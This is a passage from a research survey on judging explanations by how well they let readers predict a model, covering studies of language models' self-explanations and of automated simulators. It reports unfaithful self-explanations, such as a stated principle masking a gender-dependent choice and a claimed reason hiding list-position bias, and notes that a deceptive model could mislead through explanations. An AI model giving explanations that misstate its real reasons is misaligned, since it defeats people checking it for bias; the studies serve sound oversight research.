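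Experts can also teach others. Players had already been collecting ideas from AlphaZero's games by hand, and Sadler and Regan analysed some of them in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses a preregistered experiment and a simulation to study how a machine's discoveries spread and persist in human populations. This partly answers the objection, although a useful strategy can spread among people who copy it without knowing why it works.

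Another response is to fit the teaching to the learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should act as a tutor that tracks what the user knows and adjusts its explanations over a conversation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles that lead step by step to a superhuman concept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes a similar proposal for systems that make scientific discoveries, because different scientists may need different explanations.

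Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour, and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead. They therefore consider direct inspection of a model's internals a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They also acknowledge that evaluation is harder, because the user's replies shape the explanation. No two people get the same one, which makes controlled comparisons difficult.

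The proposal also depends on language models being able to teach well. In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, people who read explanations written by language models did no better than people who got none. But those explanations were fixed texts, and a tutor that could answer questions and correct misunderstandings might still do better.

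## Language models explaining their own answers

The grandmasters could only study AlphaZero's moves, but a language model can also write out reasons for its answer when asked. This self-explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what led to the answer. Checking it against the model's internal workings is difficult, so many researchers test whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to other questions.

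### A sandwich in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when the researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered no.

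The explanation made sense and its facts were correct, but it gave readers a wrong idea of how the model would behave. To measure how often this happens, the researchers followed these steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation seems to bear on, such as the one about pork belly.
3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infer what the model would answer to each related question. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, they say so, and the researchers drop that question.
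4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with what people inferred.

This gives two scores:

precision = the share of the remaining questions on which people's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − the mean similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If people can infer an answer to five related questions, and the model answers four of them as expected, the precision is 4/5, or 0.8. Generality depends on how similar the questions are. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "it" and "in". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three words (hard, find, Casablanca) out of six, so their similarity is 0.5. If they were the only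 two questions, the generality would also be 0.5.

An explanation can be precise without being general. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer kinds of question than "humans do not consume meat", regardless of which better matches the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality across explanations. Measuring generality also partly addresses Hase and Bansal's complaint that narrow explanations look good when people can skip inputs. In the main task, people could infer an answer for only about 59% of the related questions, and precision was calculated only on those.

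Some mismatches between a reader's inference and the model's answer may not be due to a flawed explanation. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will infer that it would say the same of pigs, which are omnivores. A model that didn't class pigs as omnivores could answer that pigs can't, without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues told people to rely on their own knowledge for such facts, because testing how the model classified every animal would have taken too long.

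### Precision without a comparison group

The main task used yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, like the one about the BLT. In the other task, the model chose which of two replies to an online post people would prefer, and GPT-4 replaced the human readers. The models tested were the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each explained its answers either by reasoning before it answered (a "chain of thought") or by justifying the answer afterwards.

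| Model | When it explained | Precision, yes-or-no questions | Precision, choice of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before answering | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | After answering | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Before answering | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | After answering | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning to be more precise when it came before the answer, since the answer could then depend on it. They found no clear difference between the two orders. The paper's text and table differ on which order did better on which task, but in both, the average gap is little more than one percentage point.

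A precision of about 80% is hard to interpret because nobody made the same predictions without the explanations. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), object that it is difficult to ensure people use the explanation rather than their own knowledge of the world. The models got about 76% of the original yes-or-no questions right, so if they did equally well on the related ones, a reader could have scored almost as high by giving the true answers.

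Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection with one of their checks, in which the models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, on questions they had originally got right. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. If readers had been ignoring the explanations, it would have stayed about the same. This shows that people followed the explanations, but not that the explanations improved their predictions of the model.

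People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent they found it. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make the model more predictable. This matters because developers do train language models on human approval, but the evidence comes from two models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

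### Much more confident, slightly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* adds a comparison of people's predictions before and after they see an explanation. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, presented as a "robot's", and asked them to predict the robot's answer to a follow-up question. The participants then saw the robot's explanation and predicted again. The study used fifty original questions and seven ways of making follow-ups. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

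| How the follow-up was made | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversing an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…") | 36% | 40% |
| Adding context ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…") | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a term ("a sports car" for "a car") | 76% | 80% |
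| Changing a quantity ("some birds" for "all birds") | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points overall, and not at all on two of the seven kinds of follow-up. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for language models. With 100 predictions per row, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

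The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the follow-up. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, participants had to guess. Sometimes an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because the robot had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger. That sounds reasonable, but the robot answered differently.

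Language models in the role of the reader gained far more, about 31 points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Again, it made little difference whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Some of this gain may not reflect better understanding. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on follow-ups with added context, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. It was probably declining to answer many of them, since Hong and Roth also report how often the models guessed. If so, an explanation that merely encouraged it to guess would have raised its score.

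Explanations also made the simulators less likely to assume that the robot would repeat its original answer. This tendency fell by 20 to 30 points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. In these cases at least, the explanations probably did more than encourage guessing.

### Closing part of the gap

An older way to test self-explanations is to plant a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the cue changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. Recent models often ignore such cues, so the test has little to detect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

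In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much self-explanations help others predict a model's answers to ordinary questions. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. Most of the datasets contain records of real people, which the researchers turned into descriptions. For example, a model might be asked whether a male patient in his forties with flat ST segments and normal blood pressure has heart disease.

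Each test used two cases that differed in no more than two features. Five smaller language models acted as simulators. They saw the first case with the explained model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases came from the same dataset, so the test didn't need artificial edits, which Mayne and colleagues point out can produce medically inconsistent patients. They also note that changing only one feature can't show how several work together.

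The same improvement is harder to achieve when predictions are already good, so they divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulation gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%, but a three-point rise from 60% is a gain of only 7.5%. The formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants.

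All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. The simulators' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. The gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, and 34.9% out of a possible 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

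Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

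When the task was to predict someone's income, explanations were misleading more often than usual if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. From the pattern across the datasets, Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. This suggests that GPT-5.2 was not hiding a preference about gender, although it looks that way. Its explanation would still have misled anyone who relied on it to check for bias.

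### Explanations borrowed from another model

A self-explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, which another model could also give. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family. This second model had given the same answer to the original question but had no information about how the first model reached it. The table gives normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

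| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped simulators more than explanations borrowed from other models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which an observer could not get from their questions and answers. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own, so most of what the simulators learned was not specific to the model being explained.

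The remaining difference is real but has several possible explanations. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model might be able to inspect its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. The difference may also arise because the two models agreed on only one case. Suppose that two models both predict heart disease for a 58-year-old with chest pain, one mainly because of his age and the other because of the pain. Each will tend to write about the feature it considers important in such patients, so its explanation will fit its own answers about similar patients better than the other model's explanation would. A model can do this without observing itself answering, as long as it applies the same medical beliefs when it answers and when it explains. A stricter test would use another model's explanation only if the two models also agreed on the neighbouring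 cases.

### Written reasons and highlighted sentences

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares self-explanations with feature attributions. Three fairly small models answered questions about a passage. To produce the feature attributions, a separate method hid parts of the passage to find which ones most influenced the answer. A template then turned the result into a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word. GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without the explanation. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

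The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
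| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Most of the gain disappeared when a language model rewrote the attributions as more natural prose. Listing three parts of the passage instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points when the explanation used sentences alone, but did not help when it combined sentences and words.

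Reasoning that the model wrote before answering was far more useful here than a justification written afterwards, although Chen and colleagues and Hong and Roth's own earlier study had found little difference. This may be because reasoning about a passage tends to repeat facts from it, some of which may answer the next question. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator had to predict the model's answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" after seeing that the model had stated in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office. This is close to leakage, because the simulator could predict that the model would give no answer even if it had learned nothing about how the model reads.

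A model's reasoning also helped to predict other models, as explanations did in Mayne and colleagues' study. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when used to predict Llama and an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, about three quarters as much.

Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model to imitate each of the three, with or without the explanations as extra training material. When they tested the students on new questions without explanations, only training on reasoning given before the answer had consistently helped. This result is harder to attribute to leakage, because the students could not see the explanations during the test.

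### Strange behaviour in real conversations

In these studies, the researchers chose the tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead collected examples of model behaviour that surprised an observer, mostly in responses to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Their automated system gives a model the same prompt 30 times and looks for something unexpected in the responses. An investigating model then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

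In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the wrong range, 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it about the range.

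Each investigation produces claims of the form "this edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought those edits were worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour in such cases. Five simulators, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the claims with the conversation alone and with the explanations added. None of the simulators did better with the explanations.

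The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigators' reports, which list the causes of a behaviour with the evidence for each. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the style the models had learned, which was to name specific edits confidently, though often wrongly. Weak simulators could still benefit because they had inferred little from the conversation itself, but strong ones replaced some of their good judgments with errors from the explanations.

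Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also be misleading. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, every time, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference.

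### Why the results disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped for every model they tested, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations of either model before training. The studies differ in at least four ways:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | A choice between two answers, mostly about a person described by a few features | Unexpected behaviour in an open-ended conversation |
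| Changed input | A similar case from the same dataset | An edit that an investigator thought might matter |
| What simulators see without the explanation | The case and the model's answer | The whole conversation, including the full response |
| Simulators | Five models below the state of the art | Five models, from fairly small to very strong |

The strength of the simulators explains why trained explanations helped some simulators and harmed others, and it fits Hong and Roth's finding that the weaker model gained twice as much. But it can't explain why untrained explanations didn't help, because they didn't help even the weakest simulator. The size of the models being explained can't explain this either, because Mayne and colleagues measured a gain even for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the smaller of Karvonen and colleagues' two models.

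Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the tasks did, and this seems likely to be a large part of the answer. A model that predicts heart disease will usually rely on the features a doctor would mention, so an explanation that sounds medically reasonable will often be roughly right. Their system, by contrast, selects behaviour because it looks odd. Gemma probably can't explain why it gave the wrong range if it doesn't identify the range as wrong. The gain in Mayne and colleagues' study also varied with the task, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

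The choice of changed inputs probably adds to this. Two patients in a dataset may differ in a feature that matters a great deal or one that hardly matters, and general medical knowledge is often enough to tell which. In the conversations, all the edits could plausibly have mattered, so a simulator needed to know which of several reasonable accounts was true of this model, and a merely plausible explanation helps little with that.

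The baselines without explanations also differ. Mayne and colleagues told their simulators only which of two answers the model had given. Karvonen and colleagues gave theirs a full response, which might already show much of what an explanation would repeat. For Gemma's mistake, that response would have included the arithmetic, followed by the wrong range.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave simulators three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none of them helped either, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviour rather than from self-explanations. The descriptions often included both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Separating these influences would require an experiment that kept the task the same and varied only the baseline or the changed inputs.

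### What a gain shows about the model's reasoning

A positive simulation gain shows that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour that the simulator didn't already have or hadn't worked out. Whether the explanation is also faithful depends partly on how "faithful" is defined. In the ordinary sense, a faithful explanation describes the model's reasoning. The evidence that self-explanations do this is weaker than the gains suggest, because explanations from other models produced most of the same gain, and a model such as Claude can't report what happened inside GPT-5.

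The case for privileged self-knowledge therefore rests on the few points that explanations from other models did not supply. A different test found no sign of such knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour, and also trained each to judge the same claims about the other. If a model had private access to its own workings, it should have learned to predict itself better than the other model did, but in both cases the other model did just as well. They caution that earlier studies had mixed results, and that an advantage might appear only with more training data. Their test used yes-or-no judgments, so it doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result about written explanations.

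A lack of gain is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be correct but omit the feature that changed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations often don't address the edit being tested. When they looked only at cases with one clear trigger, such as a single phrase, training made the models more likely to name it. They treat this result as preliminary because the same automated system produced both the training material and the test.

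### Training models to be predictable

If simulatability can be measured automatically, developers can also train for it. Chen and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Hase and Potts tried it in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Their simulator receives the original question with the model's reasoning and answer. The training is meant to produce reasoning that lets the simulator predict what the model would do with a changed question.

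Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gave an improvement of 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The difference could arise because the model only has to learn to mention one kind of influence when hints are planted, while on ordinary questions it would have to identify a different influence each time.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to answer a narrower question, whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 on new investigations, including ones from a different source of conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which they had not been trained on. So the models could learn to judge edits that someone else proposed, even though their written explanations still misled strong readers. Someone who already suspects,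 for example, that a bank's model relies on postcodes may get more use from a model that can answer a direct question than from one that writes a long explanation.

Any training of this kind can make a model more predictable either by improving its explanations or by changing its behaviour to fit what it tends to say. A bank might welcome the change in behaviour, since a lending model that followed its stated rules would be easier to oversee. But the higher score would then come from altering the model rather than from describing it better. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The model's predictions about itself were no better with the penalty than without it.

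### Answers longer than yes or no

Most of these tests use questions with short answers, because it is easy to tell whether a prediction was right, but people mostly use language models to produce longer text. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises documents and whose explanation is that named entities, meaning the people, places and organisations in the text, are important. A reader could believe this explanation and write a summary full of names that is still quite different from the model's.

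They proposed showing people the model's real summary among several fakes and asking them to pick it out. The fakes would need to leave out the names, or the explanation would not help people choose. This resembles the older test of topic models in which people looked for the word that didn't belong. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Mayne and colleagues cite that work but still describe extending their own measure from classification to free text as an open problem.

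## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Much of the evidence on self-explanations comes from simulators that are themselves language models, mainly because they are cheap. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to run 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, whereas Hase and Bansal's 39 tests with students left margins of error of around ten percentage points. But comprehensibility concerns people, and a language model may predict another model's outputs well in ways that no person could, or without using the explanation at all.

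### When the explanation gives the answer away

Suppose a classifier of film reviews explains an output with "I called this review negative because the plot drags." Because the explanation states the output, any simulator can predict it, even one that learns nothing about how the classifier treats plots. This problem, called leakage, can make a useless explanation look excellent.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a score that allows for it. They were studying written explanations generated by models, which researchers had mostly evaluated by their resemblance to explanations written by people, a measure of plausibility. The leakage-adjusted score takes three steps:

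1. The simulator sees the explanation without the input and tries to name the model's output. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, the researchers compute the simulation gain from adding the explanation to the input.
3. They average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, with a gain of 0.20, and the other 20 have a gain of −0.05. The raw gain is

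0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.15

but the adjusted score is only

(0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075

The raw gain looked good because most of the explanations leaked the output, so the simulator could get it from the explanation alone. The explanations that didn't leak it made the simulator's predictions slightly worse.

It makes sense to keep the leaking cases in the score, because an explanation that reveals the output can still be useful. "Your income of 25,000 is below our minimum of 30,000" reveals the rejection, but it is also what the applicant needs to know. However, equal weighting lets one answer change the score a lot when one group is small. Among 20 cases, a gain of −0.05 amounts to a single answer. If that answer had been right, the adjusted score would have risen by a third, to 0.10. The sorting also depends on the simulator, since a strong one can infer the output from hints that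 a weaker one would miss.

Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help a simulator, with a penalty for leakage, and found that this can raise the adjusted score.

Another solution is to withhold the explanations of the test cases, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test.

### A benchmark on which no explanation helped

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) takes this second approach. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for comparing explanation methods, and a language model makes all the predictions. Its yes-or-no questions cover twelve topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, harmful requests and power seeking.

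None of the questions has an objectively right answer. If they did, an explanation could help for the wrong reason. For example, a good essay on calculus would help a simulator predict a model that is good at calculus, even if the essay's author knew nothing about the model.

Each topic has 15 templates. A template is a short scenario with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain phrases that weren't in the simulator's training. Mills and colleagues wanted this shift because a simulator can often predict the model's answers to familiar kinds of question by interpolating between known answers, without capturing how the model reasons. They also had GPT-4 write several hundred templates per topic and kept those that were hardest to generalise to.

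The models to be explained were two small open ones, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 was the simulator. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers, and predicted the probability that the model would answer yes. In the control condition it saw nothing else. In the others, each of the ten examples came with one of four kinds of explanation:

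- a similar question to which the model's probability of answering yes was quite different
- the model's own step-by-step reasons for its answer
- scores for each word based on the model's attention, an internal measure of how much weight it gives to different words
- scores for each word from Integrated Gradients

The main measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model answers yes with probability y and the simulator predicts q, the error is

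y × ln(y/q) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

This is zero for a perfect prediction. If the model's probability is 0.8 and the simulator predicts 0.6, the value is about 0.09, close to GPT-4's average error on many of the topics.

None of the four kinds of explanation did better than the control when averaged over all topics. Some helped on individual topics. For the larger model, the contrasting questions reduced the error on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, but the model's own reasons increased the error on hiring decisions from 0.10 to 0.13.

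A null result like this could mean that the explanations were uninformative or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. Mills and colleagues checked by giving GPT-4 explanations known to be true, and its predictions in new scenarios improved. GPT-4 could evidently use a good explanation, so the null result is much better evidence that the explanations were uninformative.

The control condition was demanding, however, because ten similar questions with their answers are already an explanation by example, and the other explanations had to add something to them. A person might learn less from ten examples than GPT-4 did, and so have more to gain from an explanation. Mayne and colleagues later found gains from newer models' self-explanations, but their simulators were given only one neighbouring case.

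### Training simple agents to screen explanations

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses simulators that, unlike language models, start with no knowledge. Its method, SimEvals, trains a small machine learning model, called an agent, on the same information that a participant in a human study would see, together with the correct responses, and then tests it on new cases. If the agent does well with one kind of explanation and badly with another, researchers can avoid testing the second on people.

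Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which the human results came from Hase and Bansal. The second was counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The third was detecting whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the ages of some high earners had been replaced with the average age. For the last two tasks, they ran their own studies, each with 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers practised on 15 cases with feedback and were then tested on 15 more.

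The table compares agents and people. A GAM is a model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For the first two tasks, the agents had 16 training cases, about as many as the people had. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
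| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

Large differences between explanation methods in tests with agents also appeared in tests with people. For both groups, LIME was far ahead in counterfactual reasoning, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead in detecting faulty data. Small differences were unreliable even among the agents. In counterfactual reasoning, the bottom three methods reversed order when the agents had 1,000 training cases instead of 16.

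Accuracy also differed greatly between agents and people. Where an agent was right 94.5% of the time, people were right 69.4% of the time. Many of the workers learned how to use LIME for this task, but others didn't. So the agents could show that the necessary information was present, but not how many people would find it. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's accuracy does not measure how useful an explanation is to people.

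The comparison for forward simulation is weaker than the other two. The agents saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal's students did not in their forward test. An agent can nearly recover the output by adding up LIME's weights, and this leakage probably explains why the agents reached 100% with only 100 training cases. The human figures also appear to be the combined results for the income data, which include the counterfactual test. The agents and students therefore did different tasks, although the explanations ranked in the same order for both.

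That leaves two good comparisons with people, each with one clear divide between explanations that helped and those that did not. They are encouraging for a screening method, but limited evidence that it will work with new tasks and explanations.

### Simulators that ignore the model

ConSim tests concept-based explanations of text classifiers. One classifier, for example, predicts a person's profession from a short biography. An algorithm looks for directions in the classifier's internal activity, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, and describes each by the words that activate it most.

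The simulator, a language model, first gets a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each profession. It then reads 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them, and predicts the outputs for 20 more biographies that come without explanations. Following Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues chose the biographies so that the classifier classified exactly half of them correctly.

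Accuracy isn't comparable between different datasets or classifiers, so the study treated each experimental setting as a voter that ranks the methods by score. One method is preferred to another if it wins at least half of the votes. The ranking was fairly consistent across settings and simulators, and two of the methods for finding concepts ranked below no explanation. But the votes don't show how large the differences are, since a method can win most of them with only slightly higher scores.

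In September 2026, a partly different team (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues) published a critical follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the experiment with six datasets and 50 random samples from each. They also added two other kinds of explanation, LIME's word weights and written reasons from a small language model. The simulators were four language models with 8 to about 15 billion parameters.

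The ranking of the concept methods was broadly the same as before, but the gains were small. For three of the four simulators, average accuracy was between 64% and 68% with or without explanations. The best concept method generally added only one to three percentage points. LIME gave a significant gain for only one simulator, and the written reasons gave no significant gain for any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

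Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators mostly classified the text themselves and gave that label as their prediction, instead of working out what the classifier would do. Several results support this.

In one control condition, the simulators saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They had no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanations, so they knew nothing about the classifier. They still predicted its outputs with more than 70% accuracy on several datasets. Because the classifier was wrong in half of the cases, a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

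0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

Giving the simulators more information changed few of their predictions. Any two versions of the prompt, including the one with only the category names, led to the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases. On IMDB film reviews, simulators given no examples labelled more than 90% of the reviews correctly but matched the classifier only about half the time. They were rating the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output, which gave a score close to chance on the balanced sample.

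The quality of the explanations also seemed to make little difference. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described a concept that counted towards "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave only a concept that counted against "dentist", described by "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". The simulators' average accuracy was 71.2% with either method.

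Explanations helped most when the classification itself was difficult for the simulators, as with a dataset that required them to distinguish anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues also explicitly told the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when their own answer would differ, which generally lowered their scores.

The matched mistakes are a problem for Hase and Bansal's safeguard, which is to balance the classifier's right and wrong outputs. Balancing removes the benefit of knowing the true answer only if the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. That may be roughly true of a student, but a language model and a text classifier have both learned from large amounts of text and probably misclassify many of the same ambiguous sentences. Some of the matched mistakes may also be errors in the dataset, where both models are right and the official answer is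 wrong. In either case, the simulator can match the classifier's output by giving its own answer.

### Hiding the names of the categories

One version of ConSim is designed to block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography then still has to infer which label the classifier uses for surgeons.

Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They devised an explanation method called classes-as-concepts, in which the only concepts are the categories themselves. When the classifier's output is "surgeon", the explanation is also "surgeon", which gives the simulator no information about how the classifier works. With the real names visible, the method barely changed scores, which were within 0.2 points of the control on average.

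With the class names hidden, its explanations raised accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanations, 2.2 points more than the best genuine method did. They pair "Class_0" with "surgeon", so the simulator can infer what the labels mean and then classify the texts itself, as before.

By subtraction, the best genuine method gained about 11.6 points over the control. These scores don't show how much of that gain came from information about the classifier. Words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" reveal which label means dentist nearly as well as "dentist" does, so hiding the names in the explanations too would not solve the problem.

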